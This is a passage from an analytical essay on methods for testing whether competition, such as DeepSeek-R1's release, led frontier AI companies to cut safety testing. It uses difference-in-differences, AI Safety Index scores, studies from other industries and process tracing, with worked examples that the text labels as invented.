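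Later policy is harder to classify. Trump called DeepSeek's release "a wakeup call for our industries", according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025). If R1 made his administration more opposed to regulation, later policy was a mediator. The repeal cannot have been one, since Trump had promised it long before R1's release. The political change still mattered in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training without adequate safeguards and cited an "anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons, as Futurism reported.

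A summit in Paris that February could mislead an analyst in the other direction. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, saw it as a chance for American and Chinese companies to agree on safety measures. Companies had also promised in Seoul the year before to publish safety frameworks by the time of the summit. Meta published its first framework on February 3 and Google updated its own on February 4, so someone who knew only the dates might conclude that R1 had set off a race to the top on safety.

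Finally, R1 was part of a technical change that was already under way. OpenAI had introduced o1 in September 2024, and within months every leading company was training models to reason. The method improves an existing model through further training, so a company can produce a stronger version without starting from scratch. Releases would have come faster, and testing periods might have shrunk, even without DeepSeek.

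### R1 as evidence about risk

R1 also changed what companies believed about the dangers of AI. Singer wrote that as Chinese capabilities grew, so did the risk that a Chinese model could cause global harm. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* notes that DeepSeek had released the model's weights under a permissive license and that smaller companies could now copy its low-cost methods. A manager could conclude from this that dangerous abilities are spreading and need more testing, or that a company's own safeguards achieve less when a comparable model is free to download. Either conclusion could change a company's safety practice even if the company had no desire to beat DeepSeek.

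*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a similar problem. Two firms each decide whether to launch now or later, and neither knows whether its technology is safe. A firm that launches early wins a larger share of the market. A firm that waits can run its own imperfect tests and also learn from whether its rival's product causes harm, because the two technologies carry similar risks. A rival's launch therefore gives a firm reasons both to hurry and to wait. For a given early-launch advantage, competition produces premature launches when the risk that the technology is unsafe is fairly low. As that risk rises, firms hold back more than would be best for them jointly, each hoping to learn from the other, and at high risk neither launches early.

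A company that slowed down after ChatGPT or R1 could thus have been under strong competitive pressure and still have preferred to wait and watch. The model fits ChatGPT better than R1 because it assumes that a firm can withdraw a product that proves unsafe, and DeepSeek can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### Comparisons that would still be informative

A study could separate R1's effect from that of the change of government by comparing products within one company. R1 threatened text models that developers buy largely on price, but it hardly threatened video generators. Both kinds of product had the same managers, government and investors. If a company cut planned testing for its text models after January 20 but kept its video generator's testing schedule, R1 becomes a much more likely cause. If it cut both alike, politics or money is the more likely explanation.

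The spread of reasoning models still makes R1's effect hard to isolate, because the products it threatened were often the ones that had just adopted the new method. It would be safer to compare two reasoning products that faced R1 to different degrees. OpenAI offered o3-mini to free users, who could easily switch to DeepSeek's free app, but at first sold deep research only to people who paid $200 a month. o3-mini was therefore more exposed to R1, yet its system card came out on time while deep research's was late, the opposite of what the race explanation predicts. However, two products are weak evidence, and o3-mini was already finished when R1 arrived.

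Researchers would have to rate exposure using facts from before the launch. Tufts University cites data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The data suggest that closed models kept about 75% of usage after DeepSeek's launch and that Chinese open models took most of their share from other open models. This makes open-weight developers such as Meta look more exposed than OpenAI. But OpenAI may have kept its customers because competitive pressure made it hurry, in which case its stable share would not show that the pressure was weak.

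A researcher could separate the effects of rivalry from those of new beliefs about risk by looking at which safeguards changed. Managers who thought R1 had made their own misuse controls pointless would relax those controls across many products, including ones that didn't compete with DeepSeek. If managers instead wanted speed, they would cut whatever was delaying the threatened products, including tests for faults unrelated to R1. Altman's promise makes OpenAI the natural place to start. Comparing its release calendars as of January 19 and early February would show which launches it brought forward and how many days of testing each one lost.

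## Comparing companies that face different competition

Every American AI company faced the release of DeepSeek-R1 on the same day, but it threatened some more than others. If competition weakens safety practice, companies with the most to lose from a rival's launch should weaken theirs more than companies with the least to lose. Difference-in-differences measures this gap by subtracting the change in a less exposed group from the change in a more exposed group, where exposure is how much competitive pressure an event puts on a company or product. No published study appears to have applied the method to safety practice at frontier AI companies, so the testing times below are invented.

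### How difference-in-differences works

Let *E* be the average testing time at the more exposed companies and *C* the average at the less exposed ones:

estimate = (*E* after − *E* before) − (*C* after − *C* before)

Suppose a rival launches a strong model. At three exposed companies, the average time spent testing models falls from 30 days before the launch to 14 days after it. At three less exposed companies, it falls from 28 days to 22.

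estimate = (14 − 30) − (22 − 28) = −16 − (−6) = −10 days

Permanent differences between the groups don't affect the estimate, because the method compares each group with its own past. Anything that shortened testing by the same number of days in every group, such as a better automated test, doesn't affect it either.

The result depends on the assumption that both groups would have followed the same trend if the rival had not launched. Nobody can confirm this, but earlier periods offer a partial check. Suppose testing at the exposed companies had already fallen from 36 days to 30 in the period before the launch, while testing at the others stayed at 28. If testing at the exposed companies would have fallen by another six days without the launch, and the others would have stayed the same, the launch would explain only 4 of the 10 days.

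The choice of unit also matters when the groups start at very different levels. If new tools cut testing time by a quarter everywhere, a company that tests for 60 days loses 15, and one that tests for 20 loses 5. A comparison in days would show a 10-day effect of competition, even though competition had no effect.

### When the comparison group responds too

The estimate of −10 also assumes that the launch had no spillover, meaning that it did not affect the less exposed companies used as the comparison. That is hard to believe of AI companies, which watch each other closely and hire from the same small pool of people.

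Suppose that 4 of the 6 days lost in the comparison group were themselves a response to rivals. Only 2 days then reflect the common trend, and the true effect on the exposed companies is −16 − (−2) = −14 days. The method missed 4 days because it treated a response to competition as background:

estimate = effect on exposed group − effect on comparison group + difference in underlying trends

−10 = −14 − (−4) + 0

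If the launch had cut testing by 14 days at all six companies, the estimate would be zero. An estimate near zero therefore would not rule out that competition was weakening safety practice everywhere.

Spillovers can also exaggerate an effect. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* found a spillover among independent security researchers. After the launch of Project Glasswing, researchers who had previously searched only the code of firms with access to Claude Mythos Preview reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in other vendors' code. Anyone who compared the two bodies of code would count this shift twice, because moving 10 reports from one to the other changes the gap between them by 20. Safety staff could have the same effect if they left a company that was rushing for one that was not.

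The study takes several precautions that a study of AI companies would also need. Anthropic did not choose the firms with access at random, so the study checks earlier flaw disclosures by these firms, Chinese firms and all other firms. Each group's disclosures had fluctuated around their 2025 average until early 2026. The study ends its comparisons with the other non-Chinese firms in May, because in June Anthropic gave the model to roughly 150 more organizations without naming them. It also finds no sign that China had tightened its disclosure rules around the launch, which would have made the Chinese firms a misleading comparison. A study of safety practice has no comparison group as well isolated as those Chinese firms, because every frontier company can see a rival's launch and respond to it.

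### Ranking companies by exposure

As with the choice of events, the researcher has to rank companies by their exposure to competition before looking at the outcomes. There are at least four reasonable ways to rank them, and each also reflects something other than competition.

| Ranking | What to record before the event | What else it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the frontier | Gap between the company's best model and the leading one | How dangerous its models are, and how closely governments watch it |
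| Overlap with the rival's product | Share of the company's sales in the market that the rival entered | The type of customer, and so which faults lead to complaints or lawsuits |
| Dependence on model revenue | Share of income that comes from selling AI models | The company's age and culture |
| Financial backing | How long the company could operate without new money | Size, legal caution and what investors expect |

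A researcher who compares companies by their distance from the frontier has to state in advance which group they expect to cut safety practices more. A close race puts pressure on the leader, but some race models predict that companies further behind take more risk.

Difference-in-differences removes the effect of company culture on safety practice only if that effect stays constant over time. Suppose new evidence of danger appears in the same month as a rival's launch. A company founded around safety might respond to the evidence by testing its models for longer, while an advertising company might not. If the safety-focused company is also more exposed to competition from the rival, researchers using this method will attribute the longer tests to competition.

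These characteristics are hard to separate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' published frameworks and gave Anthropic 49% on governance, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25% and Amazon 21%, although Microsoft and Amazon both have long-established corporate governance. Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to the frontier than Microsoft and Amazon, but they are also younger and depend more on selling models.

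The paper offers three possible explanations for the scores. Frontier AI may need different governance from an ordinary corporation, the older companies may not have prioritized applying their experience to their frameworks, or companies may differ in their incentives and capacity. It suggests that companies with less capable models may face less outside pressure to document how they manage risk. That outside pressure encourages fuller documents, while the race explanation predicts that competitive pressure will lead companies near the frontier to cut corners. Both pressures grow stronger as a company approaches the frontier, so ranking companies by their distance from it would measure the combined effect.

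Using several rankings helps most when they place a company differently. Google DeepMind is near the frontier and competes directly with OpenAI, but its parent company earns most of its money elsewhere, so it counts as exposed on the first two rankings and sheltered on the last two. If it cut testing as much as OpenAI did after a rival's launch, the closeness of the race would look more important than the need for money, although that inference would rest on a single company.

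### How much six companies can prove

Return to the invented companies, and suppose that the exposed ones cut testing by 18, 16 and 14 days and the less exposed ones by 8, 6 and 4. The averages are still 16 and 6. A permutation test asks how often a result this large would appear if the "exposed" label meant nothing. The researcher gives the label to every possible set of three companies and recalculates the estimate each time. There are 20 such sets:

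6! ÷ (3! × 3!) = 20

The real grouping produces the largest fall of the 20. The one-sided *p*-value is the share of groupings with a fall at least as large as the real one, which here is 1/20, or 0.05. This is the lowest value possible with these six companies. A two-sided test, which also counts equally large rises, cannot give a *p*-value below 0.10.

One company that behaves differently is enough to weaken the result. If the exposed companies had cut 22, 21 and 5 days, their average cut would still be 16 days and the estimate still −10. But three of the 20 groupings would show a fall at least that large, so the *p*-value would be 0.15.

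The standard formulas can give much smaller *p*-values, but they are unreliable with so few exposed companies. In *Inference with few treated units*, Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) simulated data in which a treatment had no effect, then applied a common test that should wrongly detect an effect 5% of the time. It did so 22% of the time with three treated units and 100 untreated ones, and 84% of the time with one treated unit. Adding more untreated companies would not solve this, because the problem is the small number of treated ones.

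Better tests exist, but they need more data from each company. *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (Hagemann, 2018) presents a permutation test that is designed for large groups and performs well with as few as three treated and three untreated ones. A company with years of weekly testing logs might count as a large group, but one with only a handful of system cards would not.

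Permutation tests also treat the companies as interchangeable apart from their exposure. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) warns that the real estimate is not comparable to the reshuffled ones when treatment is not random or the treated groups differ systematically from the rest. The most exposed AI companies are usually the leaders, so a *p*-value of 0.05 could arise just because leaders behave differently from followers, for any of the reasons in the table of rankings.

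### Synthetic control and comparisons within one company

When only one company is clearly exposed and no single rival resembles it, researchers can use synthetic control, which compares the company with a weighted average of less exposed companies. They choose the weights so that the average matches the exposed company's record before the event, then keep them fixed. The weights usually can't be negative and must add up to 1.

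In this invented case, the figures are days of testing for three models released before a rival's launch and one released after it:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | After the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, less exposed | 36 | 32 | 28 | 24 |
| Company B, less exposed | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Three-quarters A, one-quarter B | 32 | 29 | 26 | 23 |
| Exposed company | 32 | 29 | 26 | 14 |

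The weighted average suggests that the exposed company would have tested for 23 days without the launch, so the estimated effect is 14 − 23 = −9 days. The company's testing period was already shrinking by three days per model, and the weights reproduce that decline. A plain average of A and B would have fallen by only two days, giving an estimated effect of −10 days.

Three earlier models are too few to make such a match trustworthy, because some combination of companies will often fit three numbers by chance. The method also works poorly for companies with extreme scores. Anthropic has had the top score in all four editions of the AI Safety Index, so any weighted average of the other companies would be lower. Synthetic control also doesn't correct for spillovers, and A and B may have responded to the launch too.

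Uncertainty is also hard to estimate. Alvarez and colleagues explain that with a single treated unit, researchers have to estimate it from either the untreated units or earlier periods. Using untreated units often requires many of them, and using earlier periods typically requires a long history. Frontier AI has neither. With one exposed company and five others, a permutation test cannot produce a *p*-value below 1/6, or about 0.17.

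Comparing products within one company, such as a text model that faces strong competition and a video generator that faces little, avoids some of these difficulties because culture and size are the same for both. But products in the same company can affect each other. Managers who want to release the text model quickly might borrow testers from the video team. The text model's testing might then finish early without any tests being dropped, while the video generator is tested less well. A researcher who used the video generator as the unaffected comparison would misread both changes. Google's reassignment of Trust and Safety staff after ChatGPT's release suggests that companies do move people in this way. The method also cannot explain changes to a safety framework that covers all of a company's frontier models, because there is no unaffected product to compare.

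### Grade changes in the AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index is the closest thing to a public dataset for trying these methods, because it grades the same companies repeatedly in six domains. The overall scores below, out of 4.3, come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Mistral is omitted because only the Summer 2026 edition graded it.

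| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Latest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
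| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |

A researcher could rank companies' exposure to competition by their distance from the frontier and count Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as exposed. Between the last two editions, these three companies' scores fell by an average of 0.04, while the other five companies' scores fell by 0.24. The difference, +0.20, is the estimated effect of exposure. Taken at face value, it means that close competition protected safety practice.

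That estimate fails the usual checks. Of the 56 ways to choose three companies out of eight, 10 give a result at least as large, for a *p*-value of 0.18. The two groups were also not on parallel trends. The same calculation gives +0.37 between the first two editions and −0.10 between the next two, using only the companies that appear in both editions being compared.

Ranking the companies by their dependence on AI model revenue reverses the sign of the estimate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai depend mainly on their models for revenue, and their scores fell by an average of 0.093. Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud belong to groups with other large businesses, and their scores rose by an average of 0.013. The difference between these changes is −0.11, which would suggest that dependence on model revenue weakened safety practice. Both results come from the same scores, and neither ranking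 is obviously wrong.

Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth shows that many things can move a score. In winter 2025, Meta had not completed the institute's company survey, and the institute urged it to do so. Meta returned the next one. Completing the survey is one of the ten indicators for Information Sharing, and Meta's grade in that domain rose from D- to D+, its largest gain in any domain. Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, so that gain accounts for about 0.10 of Meta's 0.22-point increase.

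Meta also improved from D+ to C- on Safety Frameworks after publishing a more detailed framework, but disclosure deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching. Its rise from D to D+ on Risk Assessment is better evidence of a change in conduct, because the institute found that Meta had run more internal and external evaluations. On Current Harms, the domain with two new indicators, Meta fell from D+ to D-. None of this shows whether Meta faced more competitive pressure than before, or whether such pressure led to the additional evaluations.

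OpenAI's fall from C+ to C reflects a drop of only 0.03, and one passage in the summer 2026 edition still lists its grade as C+. If seven experts each graded OpenAI in all six domains, they would produce 42 grades, and lowering three or four by one step would account for the whole drop. Some experts skipped domains, so even fewer lowered grades would have been enough. The panel had also gained one member and lost two since the winter.

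OpenAI's result fell more in Risk Assessment, the domain closest to actual testing, than in total. Both OpenAI and Anthropic dropped from B to C+ in that domain, where cuts made under competitive pressure ought to appear. However, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud also dropped there, from D+ or D to F, so stricter grading is at least as good an explanation. In the same edition that lowered OpenAI's grade, the Future of Life Institute also credited it with a broader set of evaluations than its competitors.

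DeepSeek's scores suggest that the series is unstable. They rose by 0.65 points and then fell by 0.55 within about a year. Part of this may reflect real changes at the company, but the swings are far larger than the differences that a study of competition would try to explain. The scale also has a lower limit, so a company that already has an F in a domain cannot score any lower, even if its safety practice gets worse.

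Even with stable grades, the researcher would have no clear event to study. The winter edition covered evidence up to November 8, 2025, just before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and the next edition covered evidence up to June 3, 2026. In those seven months, every company faced several major launches, new laws, and a sharp increase in AI capabilities, so a comparison of the two editions combines the effects of all these changes.

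Companies' reactions to the index could also distort the comparison. The Future of Life Institute wants the index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards" (*2026 Summer AI Safety Index*, 2026, a two-page summary). If the companies in the closest race care most about their public standing, the index could raise their grades while competition lowers them.

Some of the noise would be easy to reduce by having a single panel grade the evidence from both editions together, using one set of indicators. Changes in the panel or its standards would then no longer affect the comparison. Meta's new survey answers would still raise its grade, though, unless the panel set aside everything that companies had disclosed in only one edition.

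## Studies of competition and safety in other industries

There are too few AI companies, and their safety grades are too unstable, to estimate reliably how competition affects safety practice. Economists have studied similar questions in fields where they can compare hundreds or thousands of cases. They found that competition was associated with lower-quality work among scientists, credit rating agencies and vehicle inspection stations, but with fewer deaths in English hospitals.

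### Scientists who fear a rival will publish first

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets more credit than the second, so teams must weigh further refinement against the risk that another team publishes first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive with objective scores for how well each structure fits the experimental data.

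Hill and Stein could not observe how much competition each team expected. They used the protein's promise instead, meaning how heavily other scientists were likely to cite the structure. They predicted this from facts that a team would know beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. At university and industry labs, a protein near the top of the range (the 90th percentile) was 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race than one near the bottom (the 10th), where the chance was about 6%. The labs also finished the promising structure about two and a half months sooner, and its quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.)

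Adjusting for the protein's size, which is a good guide to difficulty, reduced the quality gap by only about 10%. That makes it unlikely that promising proteins have lower-quality structures mainly because they are harder to solve, rather than because of competition. Comparing projects led by the same senior scientist reduced the gap by about a quarter, so it does not arise mainly because careless scientists choose popular proteins.

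A stronger check uses structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to cover as wide a range of proteins as possible. They have less reason to race, and they publish papers on only 19% of their structures, against 83% at other labs. If promising proteins were just harder, quality should fall equally steeply with promise in both groups. In a difference-in-differences comparison, with promising and unpromising proteins in place of "after" and "before", it fell by 0.65 standard deviations at the other labs and 0.26 at the genomics groups:

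effect of competition = 0.65 − 0.26 ≈ 0.4 standard deviations

Competition would then account for about 60% of the gap, assuming that hidden difficulty affects both groups equally. The true share could be higher, because the genomics groups publish some papers and may also rush a little. Hill and Stein therefore treat 0.4 as a conservative estimate.

The genomics groups took an average of 0.6 years per structure and the other labs took 1.7, yet the genomics groups' structures were no worse, so raw working times would have been a misleading measure of quality. Much of the difference in time probably arises because other labs usually don't submit a structure until they have drafted a paper. The number of days an AI company spends on testing can be a misleading measure of the quality of its testing in the same way.

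Comparing structures by whether they ended up in a race would also have hidden the effect. Those in races were of almost the same quality as the rest, perhaps because a team can hurry for fear of a rival that never appears. Event studies of rival launches can miss this kind of hurrying too. Hill and Stein found a difference when they used human origin to predict competition, since human proteins attract extra interest for their medical uses. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and the extra competition this implied was associated with about two months less work and quality 0.2 standard deviations lower. This estimate is valid only if structures of human proteins differ in quality from others solely because of competition.

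Hill and Stein also ran an experiment. They asked structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly told some that a rival was almost certainly working on it and others that this was unlikely. Those who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, and their score for planned quality checks was 3.4% lower. Only 309 of about 3,000 biologists replied, and their stated intentions may differ from what they would do. But because the assignment was random, the difficulty of the work cannot explain the difference. In a wider survey covering nine more fields, scientists in every field planned to finish sooner when they expected a rival.

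### Inspectors who compete for customers

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower usually pays for the rating and wants a high one, while investors use it for free and want an accurate one. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business. Then the share of bond ratings issued by Fitch, a smaller agency, grew from less than a tenth in the median industry in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

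Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used this difference. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, for example, its average share rose from 8% to 28% in construction but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and road transport. They examined how ratings from Moody's and S&P changed as Fitch's share grew:

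- **Level.** Across 19,630 ratings of firms, a rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share went with a one-step upgrade for about one firm in five. When Becker and Milbourn compared each firm only with itself, the figure was one in nine and the statistical evidence was weaker.
- **Agreement with the market.** Investors demand higher interest on bonds that they consider risky. Going from low to high competition weakened the link between ratings and this extra interest by a third.
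- **Prediction.** Where competition was low, firms with speculative ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with better ratings. Where it was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. These figures come from one version of the analysis, which used S&P's ratings alone.

Becker and Milbourn then tested three other explanations and found little support for them. Only one of 25 tests found even a weakly significant link between Fitch's market share and measures of borrowing and profit, which suggests that Fitch did not simply grow fastest in booming industries. Bonds that Fitch rated tended to have slightly lower ratings from its rivals, so borrowers with good ratings do not seem to have sought Fitch out. Companies' accounts predicted defaults as well as before, which suggests that defaults had not become harder to predict. Something else about an industry could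 still have driven both Fitch's growth and the higher ratings.

Economists still disagree about whether competition inflates ratings. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the question in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, using the same measure of competition. They weighed the view that competition pressures agencies to inflate ratings against the view that agencies will not risk their reputations by doing so. The effect can also depend on which agency is the new competitor. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that S&P and Moody's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after another agency, DBRS, gained share.

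Vehicle emissions tests create a similar conflict of interest. The owner wants the car to pass, and the public wants the station to fail cars that pollute too much. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) used 28 million tests at more than 11,000 stations to compare stations with more and fewer competitors. Stations with more competitors passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose the customers they failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient.

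Areas with many stations may also have newer cars, so a high pass rate there does not prove leniency. Separate evidence shows that stations manipulate tests. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that the number of results drops abruptly at the legal limit. When a state tightened its limit, more than half the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Owners are unlikely to have repaired so many cars that quickly.

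### Hospitals that compete at fixed prices

England's National Health Service provides free care. Before 2006, local public agencies bargained with hospitals over price and quantity, and doctors referred patients to available hospitals. NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes* describes a 2006 reform that gave every patient a choice of five hospitals and paid the hospitals fixed prices. Patients also received information about quality and waiting times.

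The reform applied everywhere, but it created little competition where patients had only one hospital within reach. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) used a difference-in-differences design to compare how outcomes changed at hospitals in areas with more and less scope for competition. The data covered 162 hospitals, with about 68,000 discharges per hospital each year. The study found that patients in areas with more scope for competition became less likely to die and had shorter stays, at no greater cost.

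Hospitals could not easily move in response to the reform, so they had little control over their exposure to it. The main worry is that another change, such as a new treatment, may have reached cities, which have many hospitals, before rural areas. The result also applies only to competition at fixed prices, because both groups of hospitals had fixed prices after 2006.

### Why competition helps in some industries and harms in others

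A business has a reason to improve quality if the improvement brings in more money than it costs:

reward for quality = extra customers × profit per customer

Competition usually increases the number of customers an improvement attracts, because dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere. It often reduces the profit on each customer, because rivals cut prices. Suppose a clinic can make an improvement for $900 that would attract 10 patients, each worth $100 in profit. The improvement would bring in $1,000, so it is worth making. A rival then opens nearby, and the same improvement would now attract 20 patients. If prices stay the same, it would bring in $2,000. If a price war cuts the profit to $40 per patient, it would bring in only $800, which is less than it costs, so the clinic would no longer make it.

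Becker and Milbourn offer a related explanation for the decline in ratings. Agencies give accurate ratings to protect their reputations, which bring them future profits. Competition reduces those profits, so a good reputation is worth less. Mistakes also take a long time to discover, because agencies first rate many bonds 10 or 20 years before the borrower has to repay them.

Competition under fixed prices does not always improve quality. Bennett and colleagues argue that competition is especially likely to encourage misconduct when businesses cannot compete freely on price. For example, a vehicle emissions testing station that cannot lower its price can still attract customers by making their cars more likely to pass. The effect of competition therefore depends on what customers want and who is harmed when businesses provide it.

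| Field | Who rewards the business or scientist | What they can judge | Who suffers from poor quality | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Patients choose and the government pays | Information on quality and waiting times | Patients | Fewer deaths |
| Emissions tests | Vehicle owners | Whether the car passed | Everyone who breathes the air | More lenient tests |
| Corporate bond ratings | Borrowers | How high the rating is | Investors | Higher, less informative ratings, though economists disagree |
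| Stock analysis | Investors who use the advice | Short-term forecasts | The same investors | Better forecasts |
| Structural biology | Journals, employers and funders | Who published first, as well as quality | Later researchers | Faster, lower-quality work |

The table's information on stock analysts comes from earlier research that Becker and Milbourn contrast with their own. Like rating agencies, these analysts assess companies for investors, but the investors who use their advice pay them indirectly, and their forecasts prove right or wrong much sooner.

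Publishing measures of quality may not stop competitors from rushing. In structural biology, the Protein Data Bank publishes quality scores for every structure, yet labs still hurry because they are rewarded for being first. AI companies could also keep cutting tests after they start publishing detailed system cards, if customers and investors care more about which model is released first.

### What frontier AI lacks and what could replace it

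These studies all had many cases to compare, while frontier AI has about a dozen companies. A researcher could treat each model release as a separate case, but releases from one company share managers and policies. Thirty releases from six companies therefore provide less information than releases from thirty companies. The thousands of smaller firms that build products on frontier models are a more promising sample. They face different amounts of competition and decide how much to test, although their choices may not resemble those of OpenAI or Anthropic.

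AI models are also harder to compare than protein structures, because 20 days of testing may check a complex model much less thoroughly than a simpler one. The closest equivalent to the structural-genomics groups might be a public institute that tests the same models as the company but has nothing to sell. If, when a rival was close, the company missed more of the dangers that the institute found, the difficulty of the model could not easily explain the increase. The institute might face the same deadline, though, if the company gave it access only shortly before release.

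Most of the studies could also measure quality without relying on the businesses' own judgment. They could use patient deaths to assess hospitals and borrower defaults to assess rating agencies. The emissions results came from the stations themselves, but there were enough of them to reveal a suspicious pattern at the legal limit. AI companies make too few decisions about danger thresholds for researchers to detect a similar pattern.

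Researchers could instead adapt Becker and Milbourn's default test. Before a release, AI companies often state whether a model has a dangerous capability. Researchers could record these statements and compare them with what outside testers find later. If companies wrongly said that models lacked a dangerous capability more often when a rival was close, that would suggest competition had made their judgments less reliable. Collecting enough cases would take years, and outside testers would need to put the same effort into every model.

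Variation in competition that the companies did not choose is the hardest thing to replace. The nearest substitute would be an accident that delays a rival for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a fire at a data center. Researchers could then check whether other companies restored tests they had planned to cut. Such accidents are rare, and a fire might also affect other companies' supply of computing power.

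A version of Hill and Stein's survey experiment would be much easier to arrange. Researchers could describe an upcoming model to employees of AI companies, tell a random half that a rival was about to release something similar, and ask everyone how long they would test the model and which checks they would skip. The answers would show how employees expect to behave, though the executives who set release dates might be the least likely to reply.

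### What the studies imply for AI companies

The hospital result is the better guide to faults that customers notice, such as invented facts. The emissions result applies better to rare catastrophes, which customers cannot foresee and which would also harm people who are not customers. Even for visible faults, the hospital result is a weak basis for optimism, because the prices of AI models are not fixed and a price war could reduce the reward for improving them.

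Rating agencies and emissions stations also differ from AI companies in that they inspect other people's products, which makes them more like the outside evaluators that AI companies hire to test their models. If companies can choose their evaluators, more competition among evaluators could make their reports more lenient. A regulator may limit this effect, since the study of government ratings found that regulatory pressure weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win market share.

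Structural biologists are closer to AI developers because both groups do the work themselves and gain from finishing first. Hill and Stein expect rushing to reduce quality if coming second carries a real penalty and extra time reliably improves the work. A moderate penalty can be enough. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), they found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though they also received less attention. AI companies might therefore cut corners even if several of them can prosper in the same market. Extra time is less certain to improve the work in AI, because better automated tests could let a company work faster without missing more dangers.

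The sizes of these effects cannot be applied to AI companies. There is no way to convert 0.4 standard deviations of protein quality into days of safety testing, and the emissions and hospital results are averages over many organizations much smaller than a frontier AI company.

The consequences of rushing may also be harder to reverse in AI than in structural biology, where later teams closed about 75% of the quality gap, usually by solving the protein again from scratch. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI company can often correct a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot undo any harm the model has already caused.

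## Company statements, internal records and clauses about rivals

Studies of scientists, hospitals and rating agencies suggest how AI companies might respond to rivals, but they cannot explain why a particular company changed a practice when it did. To explain that, a researcher has to examine what the decision-makers wrote and said about the change, and in what order. AI companies have produced plenty of this material, but outsiders mostly see what the companies wrote for the public.

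### How process tracing works

Process tracing tests causal explanations of a single decision against documents, testimony and the order of events. The researcher lists the competing explanations and the evidence to expect if each were true, then judges how much more likely each document is under one explanation than under another.

Suppose that an invented company cancels an outside review of its new model nine days after a rival's launch. "Competition" and "the review was useless" are poor explanations to compare, because both could be true. It is better to state them as counterfactuals that exclude each other:

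- **Rivalry:** without the rival's launch, the company would have kept the review.
- **No effect:** the company would have cancelled the review anyway.

The researcher starts from even odds, a 50% belief in each. After a new piece of evidence, Bayes' rule gives the updated belief:

belief in rivalry = P(evidence if rivalry) ÷ [P(evidence if rivalry) + P(evidence if no effect)]

The company's chief executive tells a newspaper that competition forced the decision. The researcher thinks an executive would say this with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.5 if it were false, because competition is a convenient excuse. The researcher's probability that competition forced the decision therefore rises from 50% to about 62% (0.8 ÷ 1.3).

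Suppose the researcher had instead found an internal memo in which the head of product tells the testers that the review must be dropped because of the launch. Managers often avoid writing such things down, so the probability of finding a memo like this is only 0.3 even if rivalry was the cause. If the launch had no effect, it is 0.03. The probability that rivalry was the cause rises to 0.3 ÷ 0.33, or about 91%. The memo was less likely to turn up than the newspaper interview, but it is much stronger evidence because it is ten times as likely if rivalry was the cause as if the launch had no effect. For the interview, that ratio is only 1.6.

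If the researcher has both the memo and the interview and they are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply to 16 and belief reaches 94%. If the press office prepared the executive's answer from the memo, the interview adds no evidence and belief stays at 91%.

Failing to find a memo lowers the probability that rivalry caused the change. If the researcher has searched all the company's files, the probability falls from 50% to 0.7 ÷ 1.67, or about 42%. If the company has released a random tenth of its files, it falls only to 49%, because the memo would probably be missing from the sample even if it existed.

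The order of events can be more decisive than either document. An email cancelling the review would almost rule out the rivalry explanation if it was sent before anyone at the company knew of the rival's launch.

These probabilities are judgments that a reader may reject. Managers sometimes also invoke a rival in private to win an argument over staff or money. If this raised the probability of a misleading memo from 0.03 to 0.15, the memo would increase confidence that competition caused the change to only 67%. Researchers should therefore choose their probabilities before they read the files, and publish them.

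### Five accounts of Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

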